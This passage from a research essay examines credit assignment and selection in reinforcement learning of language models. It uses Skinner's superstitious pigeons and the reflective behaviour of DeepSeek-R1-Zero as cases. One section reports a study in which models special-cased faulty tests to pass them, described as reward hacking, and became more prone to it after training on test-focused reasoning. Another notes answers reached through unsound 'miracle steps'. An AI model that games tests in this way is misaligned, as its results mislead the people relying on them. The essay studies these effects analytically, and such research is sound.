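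Two separate choices determine what varies and competes during training. One is whether the developer scores the model's own responses or its match with a given text. The other is whether the software finds the weight change by backpropagation or by testing altered copies:

| | Backpropagation | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|
| A verifier scores the model's responses | Responses compete (RLVR) | Altered models compete |
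| The score is the match with a textbook solution | Nothing competes (ordinary supervised training) | Altered models compete |

A developer could fill the bottom right cell by scoring each altered copy on the probability it gives to the textbook solution. This would be selection among models with a purely supervised goal. If the random changes were small enough, it would on average move the weights in the same direction as ordinary supervised training, which involves no selection.

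## Which parts of a response are reinforced

A verifier gives one verdict on a whole response. The response that solved 487 + 356 by rounding up may also open with "Sure!" and close with "And there we have it!", and the verdict covers those words as well as the rounding. Engineers use the term *credit assignment* for the problem of working out which actions were responsible for a reward. How training handles this problem determines what a reward strengthens, and so what selection could be acting on.

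### One reward for every token

Since the log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, the contribution of response i to the update splits into one term per token:

$$Z_i\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x) = \sum_t Z_i\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x,\, y_{i,<t})$$

Here y_{i,t} is token t of response i, and the subscript "<t" stands for all the tokens before it. The response weight Z_i is the same in every term. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) notes that both REINFORCE and GRPO give every token the same signal in this way. If the response weight is +1.73, the update multiplies the gradients for "500" and for the exclamation mark after "Sure" by 1.73. The resulting changes differ in size because a token that the model was almost certain to write has a very small gradient, but this difference doesn't depend on how useful the token was. *Guidance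 Contrastive Token Credit Assignment for Discrete Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the same problem in mathematical reasoning, where punctuation and linking words get as much credit as the derivation.

The problem grows with the length of the response. DeepSeek-R1 writes about 23,000 tokens on average for a problem from the 2025 AIME, according to *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026). Agents that use tools over many turns can produce far more. If an agent makes one bad tool call on turn 3 and the task fails, dozens of sensible later actions receive the same penalty. Zhang counts 56 methods for assigning credit more finely, all published between January 2024 and July 2026.

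*OPPO* (2026) gives a formula for ideal credit. Let V be the chance that the model succeeds if it continues from a given point. A token's credit is the change in V when the model writes it. Suppose a model solves a problem 40% of the time overall, 80% of the time if it checks its work, and 30% of the time if it doesn't. Starting a check raises V from 0.4 to 0.8, so it gets a credit of +0.4. A closing remark that leaves V at 0.8 gets none. If the response passes, the remaining 0.2 goes to whichever tokens settled the outcome, and the credits add up to 1 − 0.4, or 0.6.

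Giving every token the same reward agrees with this ideal on average, at least in plain REINFORCE. Suppose the model ends half its responses with "And there we have it!", regardless of whether the answer is right. In one group of eight responses, two are correct and both include the remark, as do three of the six incorrect ones. With GRPO's weights of +1.73 for correct responses and −0.58 for incorrect ones, the pushes on the remark add up to about +1.7. In another group, neither correct response has the remark and three incorrect ones do, so the total is about −1.7. Over many groups these pushes cancel, unlike those on a useful step.

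So treating tokens equally mainly adds noise. The remark's frequency can still drift because each group is finite, and the verifier does not bring it back to one half. Larger groups reduce the drift.

### A useless remark that spreads

A remark can also become more common for a reason that further sampling will not remove. Suppose now that the model checks its work in 20% of its responses. It adds the remark after 80% of its checks, but to only 10% of the responses without a check. The pass rates are 80% and 30% as before, and the remark itself makes no difference. If each round refits the model perfectly to its correct responses, the frequencies change as follows:

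| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses with a check | 20% | 40% | 64% | 83% | 100% |
| Responses with the remark | 24% | 38% | 55% | 68% | 80% |

The remark becomes more common during training because checks do. The probability of the remark after a check stays at 80% throughout. At the start, responses with the remark pass 63% of the time and the others 33%. Someone who compared only these rates might wrongly conclude that the remark helps, and a larger sample would make that conclusion look more certain.

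Once every response contains a check, the share of responses with the remark stops rising, but it doesn't fall. Even a KL penalty wouldn't reduce it, since the reference model also adds the remark after 80% of its checks. Further rounds of sampling reduce it only if the remark lowers the reward. For example, if the remark sometimes leads the model to change a right answer, checked responses might pass 76% of the time with the remark and 80% without it. The ratio of responses with the remark to responses without it would then shrink by 5% per round, and after 30 rounds the remark's share would have fallen from 80% to 46%. A small penalty for length would have a similar effect.

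The phrase "Let me check that" is useful when it comes before the check. A language model generates each token based on the text so far, so writing the phrase makes a check more likely. The phrase deserves credit until the model has learned to check without it.

A researcher can tell these cases apart with an experiment that Zhang describes. The researcher goes back to the point just before the phrase, continues once with the phrase and once with an alternative, keeps the rest of the procedure the same, and averages the difference in reward over many repetitions. The result depends on the alternative chosen, so a phrase has no single amount of credit.

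Elliott Sober's *The Nature of Selection* distinguishes selection *of* from selection *for*. Sober describes a toy in which balls of several sizes fall through a series of sieves, and only the smallest, which all happen to be green, reach the bottom. There is selection *of* green balls, because they end up at the bottom, but selection *for* smallness, because their size let them through. In the example above, there is selection *for* checking but only selection *of* the remark. The covariance term in the Price equation is positive for both, so it can't distinguish them.

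### Food on a clock

Skinner thought accidental credit could produce elaborate behavior. In *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948), he put hungry pigeons in a cage where a clock presented food at regular intervals, typically every 15 seconds, whatever the bird was doing. Six of the eight birds developed habits so distinct that two observers could agree on every instance. One turned counterclockwise two or three times between feedings, and another repeatedly thrust its head into an upper corner.

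Skinner explained this as a feedback loop: a bird happens to be doing something when food arrives, so it does that more often, which makes it likely to be doing the same thing when food arrives again. Over many hours, one bird's habit changed from a sharp movement of the head to a hop from the right foot to the left. The bird hopped more than 10,000 times after the food stopped. When Skinner later extinguished the habit a second time and restarted the timed feeding, the bird started walking around the cage instead, as one would expect if the food had reinforced the hop by chance.

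Staddon and Simmelhag repeated the experiment in 1971 and recorded behavior more systematically, with an observer logging what the birds did in each second between feedings over dozens of daily sessions. The birds' behavior settled into a regular order. Soon after food, they did things such as turning or flapping their wings, but they were rarely doing these things when the next food arrived. Later in the interval, they began what Staddon and Simmelhag called the terminal response, which continued until the food appeared. For nearly every bird and schedule, this response was pecking at the wall that held the feeder.

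The way pecking became established is the strongest evidence against Skinner's account. In the early sessions, three of the four birds spent most of their time with their heads in the feeder opening. This behavior coincided with food most often, so accidental reinforcement should have strengthened it. Instead, pecking abruptly replaced it. One bird switched between its seventh and eighth sessions without having pecked in any earlier session. When two of the birds later had to peck a key to get food, the overall pattern of their behavior hardly changed.

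Timberlake and Lucas (1985), in *The Basis of Superstitious Behavior*, disagreed with both accounts. Their pigeons, fed every 15 seconds, rarely pecked the wall under the basic procedure. Instead, they stepped from side to side along it, bobbed their heads and bumped it with their breasts. The four birds in the first experiment behaved almost identically within the first two days. If their habits had formed by chance, they should have differed from bird to bird. When the feeder was moved to the middle of the floor, pigeons circled it, much as they do when looking for food on the ground. Timberlake and Lucas concluded that regular feeding brings out feeding behavior typical of the species.

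Staddon and Zhang (1989), in *Response Selection in Operant Learning*, explicitly treated the matter as credit assignment and tested Skinner's loop in a simulation. Each of four identical activities had a strength that decayed and fluctuated at random, and the strongest one occurred. A reward increased each strength in proportion to its current value, so the activity under way gained most. With a reward at every step, one activity could dominate for hundreds of steps before another took over. With a reward at only half the steps, these runs were much shorter. All published demonstrations of superstition used intermittent food, so Staddon and Zhang thought Skinner's loop was unlikely to explain them. The loop can work in their simulation, but not very well when rewards are intermittent, as they were in the experiments.

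The superstition experiments with pigeons show that behavior can change markedly under reward without the reward having selected it. They are not a failure of selection by consequences, because nothing the birds did affected the food. For language models, these results suggest checking whether a seemingly new habit was already likely before attributing it to a reward.

### Random rewards for language models

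*Spurious Rewards* (Shao et al., 2025) tested a close equivalent of giving an animal food on a clock, regardless of its behavior. It trained models with rewards that carried no information about whether an answer was right. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), random rewards raised the accuracy of one model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, by 21.4 percentage points on a standard set of mathematics problems, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Other model families gained little or got worse, and Qwen's gains largely vanished on the 2025 AIME.

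*Spurious Rewards* reports that under uninformative rewards, the share of the Qwen model's responses that reasoned in program code, without running it, rose from 65% to over 90%. It attributes the rise to GRPO's clipping, which limits how much a token's probability can increase. With a limit of 20%, for example, a rare token's probability can rise from 5% only to 6%. The limit never affects a token already at 90%, because a 20% increase would take it above 100%. Random rewards push tokens' probabilities up and down equally often, but the limit blocks more of the increases for rare tokens, so the model's common habits become more common.

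Other researchers dispute this. One group found that the Qwen model could reconstruct 54.6% of the test problems from the first 60% of each one, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model, which suggests that Qwen's pretraining data included the test. If so, random rewards might bring out memorized answers. Another group calculated that the clipping effect is too small to provide a learning signal, and found that random rewards improved some other models as well. *Checking the Checkers* treats the question as open because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also describes experiments in which random rewards did not reliably help and sometimes did harm.

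On any of these accounts, the rewards did not select code for being useful. The result resembles Timberlake and Lucas's finding more than Skinner's explanation, because a strong existing habit increased, rather than whatever happened to come before a reward. A rise in a behavior during RLVR is therefore weak evidence that the verifier's rewards selected for it, unless a run with random rewards fails to produce the same rise.

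### Right answers with the wrong reasoning

Unwanted features can also survive a filter that judges every outcome correctly. *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* (2025) used programming problems in which one of the tests shown to the model was wrong. A model could pass that test only by writing a special case for it, which counted as a hack. When prompted to pass the tests even if this required special cases, GPT-4o-mini hacked in 28% of its responses. The experimenters then sampled ten responses per problem, removed every hack, and inspected the remainder by hand, leaving 146 honest solutions.

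They trained the model on these solutions with the leading prompt removed, much as STaR removes its hints. The trained model hacked significantly more often than before on new problems of the same kind. When they kept the leading prompt in during training, hacking decreased.

The reasoning that came before the honest code probably explains this. Half of the responses mentioned the tests, and 32% stated an intention to pass them. In one, the model considered a workaround for the incorrect tests but then wrote the correct function. The filter selected for honest code, but this was also selection of the test-focused reasoning that came with it. Training then taught the model to reason that way without being urged to.

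Several details limit what this experiment shows. The suspicious reasoning came from the leading prompt, and the filter only failed to remove it. The training was supervised and used a small, fixed set of texts. Training on the same data reduced hacking in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often, though they still hacked more than they did after ordinary training. The experimenters had not yet tried training on the code alone, which would directly test whether the reasoning was responsible. They don't think this mechanism explains why leading models hack.

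*Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes. Before giving a path, each model wrote out its reasoning as a trace of A*, a standard search algorithm, recording which squares it had considered. A program then checked every step to test whether the trace was a valid run of A* on that maze.

Some models trained on traces that belonged to other mazes. They did about as well as models trained on the right traces, and sometimes much better:

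| Training text | Paths correct, first type of maze | Paths correct, second type of maze |
|---|---|---|
| Path only | 10.0% | 0.0% (trained on first type) |
| Correct trace, then path | 79.9% | 56.2% |
| Another maze's trace, then path | 83.3% | 89.1% |

Except where noted, each model was tested on the type of maze it had trained on. The swapped traces were never valid for the maze in question, so their content can't have been what helped.

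GRPO then rewarded only correct paths. For the model trained on correct traces of the second type, accuracy rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of correct paths with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. In the first type of maze, accuracy rose to 89.6% and validity stayed at about 98%. The model with swapped traces reached 99.5% accuracy in that type of maze, but none of its traces were valid.

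The fall in validity resembles the drift in the form of the pigeon's head movement. When the reward depends on the path, the trace can change as long as the path remains correct. This doesn't explain why validity collapsed in one case and held in the other. The traces may still have been useful even where their validity fell. *State over Tokens* (2025) argues that reasoning tokens carry the state of a computation from one step to the next, and that reading them as English may not reveal what they do in that computation. If so, outcome rewards could select for tokens that carry useful information while their readable meaning drifts.

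*Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found many correct answers with unsound derivations in ordinary mathematics. Some solutions reach the right answer through an invalid step, such as simplifying 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the sixes. Others contain what the paper calls a miracle step, where the right answer appears suddenly after a failed derivation. When the model had to guess the answers to problems with miracle-step solutions without reasoning, the right answer was among its 64 most probable guesses 83% of the time, compared with 63% for problems with other unsound solutions. The model had probably memorized some of the answers, and a verifier that checks only the answer rewards recall as much as derivation.

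### Rewarding the steps

Mang and colleagues replaced the verifier with a second model that scored the whole derivation against a list of criteria for the problem. Miracle steps became 71% less common. On the 2024 AIME, the share of problems for which at least one of 1,024 attempts was correct and soundly reasoned rose from 26.7% to 62.6%. Each response still received a single score that applied to all its tokens, so the improvement came from changing which responses pass rather than from assigning credit more precisely within them.

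Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, changed the credit assignment as well. They first had each step judged separately in 1,000 responses from a model with eight billion parameters. In responses with a correct answer, 18.2% of the steps were wrong, and in responses with an incorrect answer, 49.9% were right. Training with a single reward per response reinforces those wrong steps and discourages those right ones.

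These percentages measure how noisy individual updates are, so they make the problem look worse than it is. A correct step that occurs in a failed response also occurs in successful ones, and over many samples the updates add up to reflect its real effect on success. A more lasting problem is a wrong step that doesn't change the answer, such as getting −5 instead of 5 before taking the absolute value. The updates to such a step average zero, so outcome rewards never select against it, however many responses the developer samples.

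In Xie and colleagues' method, a language model judge ties each criterion to a particular step. The method compares a step's score with the scores of corresponding steps in other responses to the same problem, and adds the result only to that step's tokens. The usual reward for a correct answer still applies to the whole response. This raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks by 3.57 percentage points compared with using the criteria to give each response a single score. On the 2025 AIME, the share of responses with a correct answer and no wrong steps rose from 34.5% to 46.7%.

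The model trained with one score per response kept rewriting and rechecking its steps in 48.1% of its responses, often without finishing, because the criteria gave credit for visible checking. Step rewards reduced this to 26.5%. So finer rewards can select for sound steps, but they also create new opportunities to select for whatever the judge scores highly.

### What is being selected

A token is too small to be the unit of selection, although every token has its own term in the update. Writing "500" can help one response and ruin another, and an ordinary verifier never tests it separately from the rest of the response. Step rewards come closer to making a unit smaller than the whole response possible, because each step gets its own score.

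The verifier checks a complete response, but an exact response is usually too unlikely to recur. The 100-token solution considered earlier had a probability of about 10⁻³⁰. If an update made it a thousand times as likely, the model would still practically never write it again, but it would write similar responses.

Skinner would say that training reinforces an operant, here the class of all responses that end in the right total. This class recurs, the verifier defines it, and a developer can measure its frequency before and after an update. Smaller classes, such as responses that include a check, also count as operants if they pass more often than others. The operant seems to be the best description of what training selects *for*, but it leaves out much of what is reinforced along with it. For example, two models can produce correct programs equally often while one reasons about the problem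 and the other about the tests, and they can then behave differently when the prompt changes.

That is a reason to look for the unit inside the model. The behavioral selection model, from the Alignment Forum essay on AI motivations, does this by attributing an AI's decisions to "cognitive patterns", which are computations inside the system that influence its actions in certain contexts. One example is a circuit that makes a robot more likely to reach for trash when trash is in view. A pattern's influence is the extent to which the system would act differently without it, and the pattern is selected when its influence grows.

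One can estimate how strongly training selects a pattern by working out which actions the pattern leads to, then using a causal diagram to trace how far those actions cause the pattern to keep its influence when people use the system. Besides selection, the essay allows for what it calls priors, such as habits from pretraining and a possible bias toward simpler patterns. A pattern that training favors may never appear if the model never tries the behavior that would reveal its advantage.

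This account fits Hull and colleagues' definition of selection because responses interact with the environment and something in the weights carries the effect forward. It also explains how patterns with the same effect in training can lead to different behavior later. Its weakness is that nobody can yet list a large model's patterns and measure their influence before an update. Without such a measurement, saying that a pattern was selected may mean only that the behavior increased.

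Reward also may not strengthen the computation that produced a response. In the discussion of *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, Alex Turner, who had suggested that perfect labels might not be enough, took the result as evidence that reward reinforces the computations that led to it. A commenter agreed that training clearly makes the written reasoning more likely, but noted that the gradient points toward whatever change most easily makes those tokens more likely. In principle, that change could strengthen a different computation from the one that wrote them. The experiment supports the claim that training reinforces written reasoning, but it doesn't test whether training also reinforces the hidden computation behind it.

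As its author later wrote, the behavioral selection model leaves out some important influences, above all the effect of an AI's own reflection and deliberation on its motivations, which might turn out to be the dominant influence. The model also omits many of the specific ways a motivation could arise. The author expects that systems that can remember, keep learning and communicate with one another will keep changing after training through something like cultural evolution, as people have. That would be selection at Skinner's cultural level, which a model built around one system's training rewards would not cover.

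## Explaining reasoning behaviors that appear in post-training

DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by applying GRPO directly to a base model, without a supervised stage first. As training went on, the model wrote longer reasoning, checked its own results, and sometimes gave up on one approach and tried another. None of these behaviors earned a reward in itself. They are the best-known behaviors to have appeared in post-training, so they are a good test of whether a selectionist account explains anything.

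### The behaviors in DeepSeek-R1-Zero and later models

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a simple setup. The model was prompted to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. It got one reward for a correct answer and another, of equal weight, for following this format. Each step used 16 responses to each of 32 questions, and training ran for 10,400 steps. First-attempt accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

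The average response grew steadily longer during training. DeepSeek also counted how often the model used ten words that its researchers associated with reflection, such as "mistake", "verify" and "wait", and the count rose five- to sevenfold. The word "wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000. Midway through one algebra problem, the model wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here."

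Part of the rise in reflective words may follow from the longer responses. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared DeepSeek-R1-Zero with its base model on 500 competition problems. Average length grew about eightfold, from 621 to 4,965 characters for correct responses and from 1,039 to 8,206 for incorrect ones. If DeepSeek counted words per response, reflective words may have become no more frequent relative to the rest of the text. The comparison is rough, because the word counts and the response lengths probably come from different problems, and "wait" clearly did become more frequent. But the growth in length needs explaining at least as much as the reflection does.

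The sudden rise of "wait" may also have an external cause. DeepSeek cut off responses at 32,768 tokens until step 8,200, then raised the limit to 65,536. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes a jump in accuracy and length at that step to the new limit. A response cut off before its answer cannot earn the accuracy reward, so the higher limit let some responses succeed that would previously have failed. The spikes in "wait" began at about the same time, so they may reflect a change in the model's environment more than a sudden discovery.

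Later models behave similarly. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) studied eight reasoning models with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters. All of them tended to keep reasoning after reaching an answer, and this extra reasoning took up 17% to 48% of their tokens.

### What a selectionist explanation has to show

"Reinforcement learning produced self-checking" says only which kind of training came before the behavior. To explain the behavior by selection, one has to show that:

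- before the rewards increased it, the model checked its work in some responses and not in others;
- checking raised the chance of a reward;
- checking became more common because it raised that chance.

The last of these claims does not follow from the other two, so each needs its own evidence. A habit could be present from the start and useful, yet spread for an unrelated reason, such as a quirk in the training formula that favors long responses.

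### Checking and backtracking before training

Liu and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1-Zero's base model on the 500 problems, using the same prompt format as DeepSeek. The base model already reflected on its work in a fair number of responses. In one, to a problem about Pascal's triangle, it wrote, "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." To avoid counting stray words, Liu and colleagues counted a response as reflective only if both a keyword list and a second language model identified it as such. Nearly all the base models they tested produced responses that met this standard. The common phrases differed by model family, with "double-check" common in Qwen models and "think again" in Llama models, which they attribute to different pretraining data.

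*DeepSeek-R1* gives a similar account. The base model was pretrained on web pages and e-books that included a great deal of mathematics and code, and some of the pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. The paper says that this exposure lets the base model generate plausible solutions, and that reinforcement learning can then identify and improve the good ones.

How common a behavior seems before training depends on the prompt. Liu and colleagues found that a small Qwen mathematics model averaged 33.1% on five benchmarks when given only the question, but 7.9% with DeepSeek's prompt format. With suitable training problems, reinforcement learning raised the average to about 40% with either prompt. Under DeepSeek's format alone, training would seem to add 32 percentage points, but about 25 of those points only restored performance that the format had suppressed. Reflection that seems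 absent from a base model might likewise appear under another prompt.

These observations establish that the behavior existed beforehand, but not that its existence made a difference. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) tested whether it did. They gave two three-billion-parameter base models, one Qwen and one Llama, the same reinforcement learning on the number puzzle Countdown. Both started with low scores, but Qwen reached about 60% and Llama about 30%.

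Gandhi and colleagues looked for four behaviors in the models' responses: verification, backtracking (abandoning an approach that is failing), setting subgoals, and backward chaining (working backward from the target). The Qwen base model did all four much more often than the Llama model. They then gave Llama some supervised training before the reinforcement stage, to see which kinds of text would help it catch up:

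| Llama's extra training text | Result after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| None | About 30% |
| Empty reasoning, or placeholder text as long as real reasoning | About 30% to 35% |
| Countdown solutions that use all four behaviors | As good as Qwen or better |
| The same kind of solutions, but all with wrong answers | As good as with correct solutions |
| Mathematical documents rich in the behaviors | About as good as Qwen |
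| Mathematical documents with little of the behaviors | Limited improvement |

The row for wrong answers is the most informative, because Llama can't have learned correct Countdown solutions from text that contained none. It gained habits that it had rarely shown before, and these made the later rewards more effective. The placeholder text did not help, so longer responses alone were not enough. Llama learned the habits from text that another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had written, so by Jerne's criterion instruction supplied the variants and any selection came afterward.

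Liu and colleagues obtained a related result in mathematics with the same Llama model. Reinforcement learning raised its average score only from 3.3% to 6.8%. After additional pretraining on mathematical text, it raised the score from 6.0% to 14.8%. After still more pretraining on questions joined to their answers, it raised the score from 0.1% to 20.7%. The version with the lowest initial score gained the most, so a base model's score is a poor measure of how much useful variation the model contains.

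### Whether reflection raises reward

Backtracking should help a model reach correct solutions because, as *How Much Backtracking is Enough?* (2025) points out, the chance of getting every step right falls quickly as a solution gets longer. With 20 steps and a 95% chance of getting each one right, a solution succeeds 36% of the time. If the model noticed half of its errors and redid those steps once, it would succeed about 59% of the time, provided it never abandoned a correct step.

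Actual models correct themselves much less than this. Kang and colleagues used a language model to find every point in a response where an answer appeared, then compared each answer with the next. In more than 90% of cases, the later reasoning only confirmed the earlier answer. It corrected a wrong answer in usually less than 2% of cases. The final answers were 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points more accurate than the first ones. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

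Kang and colleagues also compared two models before and after reinforcement learning. First-answer accuracy rose by 7.7 points in one model and 4.6 in the other, while the contribution of later reflection rose by only 0.1 and 0.3 points. The training seems to have improved the models' first answers rather than their ability to correct wrong ones.

Still, a small benefit can be enough for selection. When Kang and colleagues stopped one model's reasoning at its first answer, its accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%. Suppose that responses with and without reflection after the first answer passed at those rates, and that each round of training refitted the model perfectly to the responses that passed. Reflection that was initially present in 10% of responses would appear in about half of them after 50 rounds. The verifier does not penalize extra tokens, so training does not select against reflection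 on problems where it is useless. This would fit the finding that models reflect a lot on easy problems.

Kang and colleagues' definition also leaves out backtracking within the first attempt, because they counted reflection only after the first complete answer. In Countdown, a model often drops a failing approach before it reaches any answer, which would improve its first answer. The better first answers after reinforcement learning could therefore come partly from checks made earlier in the response.

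d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked at changes of strategy anywhere in a response. They trained small Qwen and Llama models with GRPO on mathematics, cryptic crosswords and Rush Hour, a sliding-block puzzle, and had GPT-4o label more than a million responses. Only 6.3% contained a change of strategy, and the share did not grow during training. In the smallest model, responses with a change were correct 2.6% of the time and the others 16.4%.

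That comparison makes changes of strategy look worse than they are. About 83% of that model's changes occurred in Rush Hour, which it almost never solved anyway. In mathematics alone, accuracy was 14.4% with a change and 32.7% without. Comparing responses to the same problem reduced the gap from about 18 points to about 8. In crosswords, accuracy was slightly higher with a change, but the difference could have been due to chance.

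A model is more likely to change course when an attempt is already going badly, so even the gap of 8 points doesn't show that changing course does harm. To measure the effect of reconsidering, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro caused it by querying the model again with an added sentence telling it to reconsider. In mathematics, accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. The second attempt corrected 50,574 wrong answers and made 23,500 right ones wrong. Crossword accuracy rose by less than half a point. Reconsidering can therefore help substantially, although these models seldom did it usefully on their own.

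Their finding that such changes did not become more common is weak evidence about DeepSeek-R1-Zero, because their training lasted at most 1,000 steps and raised mathematics accuracy by only 4 to 8 points. Liu and colleagues studied DeepSeek-R1-Zero itself, sampling 100 responses to each of a set of questions on which it sometimes reflected. On nearly half of the questions, the reflective responses were no more accurate than the others. This comparison has the same weakness, because the model may reflect when a response is already going wrong.

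*Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) provides the most favorable evidence, but from a different kind of system: models that reason through internal states without writing words. At each step, the researchers recorded which answer to a multiple-choice question the model favored. In 32% of cases, the model held one answer for at least three steps and then settled on another. Accuracy was 34% higher in these cases. The abandoned answer was the wrong option that most resembled the question 72% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. The pattern looks like real error correction, although here too the researchers neither forced the model to reconsider nor prevented it from doing so.

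Checking and backtracking probably raise reward, but how much depends heavily on the task. The benefit is small when a model has already reached an answer to a mathematics problem, and seems larger in puzzles that require search.

### Why the behaviors spread

Gandhi and colleagues' primed Llama model provides the best evidence that reward caused the spread. The model acquired all four behaviors together, from the same text. Reinforcement learning then made backtracking and verification more common and subgoal setting and backward chaining less common. A general tendency toward longer responses would not easily explain changes in opposite directions.

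The behaviors that declined did not do so in every case. When Llama had learned only backtracking and backward chaining, backward chaining persisted through training. We would expect this if a behavior's success depends on its competitors, as in the earlier example, where quick solving grew until checking became common. But backward chaining may have persisted only because it occurred in the same responses as backtracking.

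The experiment didn't include a run with random rewards. *Spurious Rewards* found that a Qwen mathematics model increasingly reasoned in code even when its rewards had nothing to do with correctness, so some increases must have a cause other than rewarding correct answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* argues that under random rewards, clipping steadily makes a model's responses less varied, but that the loss of variety alone doesn't improve accuracy.

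*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the Qwen result to memorized test problems. It compared random rewards with two other misleading kinds, one given only for wrong answers and one given for matching a wrong answer that the model often gave. According to *Checking the Checkers*, only correct rewards produced stable gains on a benchmark that the model could not have seen. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) examined the model's internals and proposed that specific layers switch it from reasoning to recall. But it treated a question as leaked whenever the model got it wrong before training and right afterward, so its evidence partly assumes its conclusion.

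*Mirage or Method?* (2025) contains the kind of comparison a selectionist needs. In a general-purpose Qwen model solving logic puzzles, correct rewards made reasoning in code less common, whereas random rewards and rewards for format had no significant effect on it. The decline therefore depended on the rewards being correct. The same kind of comparison would work for reflection, but *DeepSeek-R1* does not report one.

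GRPO's formula contains another possible cause. In its original form, it divides each response's contribution to the update by the length of the response, L_i:

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \sum_i \frac{Z_i}{L_i}\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x,\,y_{i,<t})$$

With two correct responses out of eight, the response weights are +1.73 and −0.58. Each token then gets the following weight:

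| | Response of 100 tokens | Response of 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +0.0173 | +0.0017 |
| Incorrect | −0.0058 | −0.0006 |

The update divides each response's contribution by its length. If one failed response is ten times as long as another, both receive a score of zero, but the update discourages each token of the longer one only a tenth as much. Incorrect responses therefore tend to get longer. Among correct responses, the same division favors short ones.

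Liu and colleagues removed the divisions by length and by standard deviation from GRPO and called the result Dr. GRPO. They trained a small Qwen model with each version. In both runs, responses at first grew longer as rewards rose. Responses kept growing after rewards had nearly leveled off under ordinary GRPO but not under Dr. GRPO, which also produced much shorter incorrect responses. Accuracy was about the same. The bias therefore explains some of the growth in length, but not the part that accompanied the rising rewards.

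Five popular open-source implementations of PPO, including the library that Gandhi and colleagues used, had the same bias. The bias may have lengthened responses in their experiments, but it doesn't account for their main result, because all their versions of Llama went through the same procedure and only some improved.

It is uncertain whether the bias affected DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The formula in *DeepSeek-R1* treats each response as a single unit and doesn't show a division by length. Liu and colleagues' measurements also give little sign of the bias. It should lengthen incorrect responses more than correct ones, but incorrect responses were 1.67 times as long as correct ones before training and 1.65 times afterward. The problems the model still got wrong after training were presumably harder, which should have raised the ratio even without a bias. So the bias probably wasn't the main reason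 DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning got longer.

Where the bias operates, it does not meet Hull and colleagues' requirement that success cause the difference in replication, because long failed responses decline more slowly than short ones though they are no more successful. A model's responses can therefore grow longer during reinforcement learning without selection for length.

For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, there is strong evidence that reflection existed before post-training and moderate evidence that it helped. It is reasonable to infer from smaller experiments that reflection spread because it helped, but DeepSeek did not demonstrate this.

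### Frequency, ability and mechanism

Asking why a model checks its work could mean asking why it checks so often, how it is able to check at all, or what happens inside it when it does. A history of reinforcement mainly explains how often it checks. If checking spread because responses that included it earned more reward, that history explains why a model that once checked its work in a few responses now does so in most of them.

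Reinforcement explains much less about the ability itself. Llama could not make much use of its rewards in Countdown until it had learned from other text how to backtrack. Gandhi and colleagues searched 200,000 documents from two collections of mathematical web text and found that verification and backtracking were rare even there. A base model's ability to check its work probably depends on having seen enough passages that show these behaviors. Reinforcement can contribute to an ability when training builds it up in stages, as Neander argued for natural selection. The merged steps in Abdulsalam and colleagues' artificial grammar are a better example of this than "wait", which the base model could already use.

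Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied an eight-billion-parameter Llama model and a version of it that DeepSeek had trained on DeepSeek-R1's responses. Models represent information as long lists of numbers, and a "direction" is a particular pattern of change in those numbers. Ward and colleagues found a direction in the base model that caused backtracking when they added it to the trained model's computation, but not when they added it to the base model's.

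The base model already had a representation that could be used for backtracking, but supervised training had to connect it to the behavior. Ward and colleagues call this repurposing. They think several such directions may work together, which would make the one they found only part of the mechanism.

*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) tried to recreate the difference between a base model and a reasoning model. It sorted reasoning into categories using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into recurring components. As the base model wrote, the method added the base model's own direction for a category of reasoning to its internal activity, at moments chosen with the reasoning model's help. The share of the reasoning model's performance this recovered depended strongly on how that model had been trained to reason. The paper concludes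 that reinforcement learning and supervised training on another model's reasoning teach fundamentally different things.

If that is right, Ward and colleagues' finding may not apply to DeepSeek-R1-Zero, because the model they studied had learned by imitation. The paper's title also seems too simple as a general rule. In Ward and colleagues' case, adding the right direction at the right moment did not make the base model backtrack, so training had taught the model more than when to backtrack.

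Knowing the mechanism would not explain why the behavior is common either. A circuit that makes a model write "wait" could have gained its influence through correct rewards, imitation, or a bias in the formula, and it might look much the same in each case. Nor would a record of every response and reward be enough to determine the circuit. One reason for caution is that, in Hoy and colleagues' comparison, GRPO and an evolution strategy reached nearly the same accuracy by changing the weights in almost perpendicular directions.

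### Whether checking has a function

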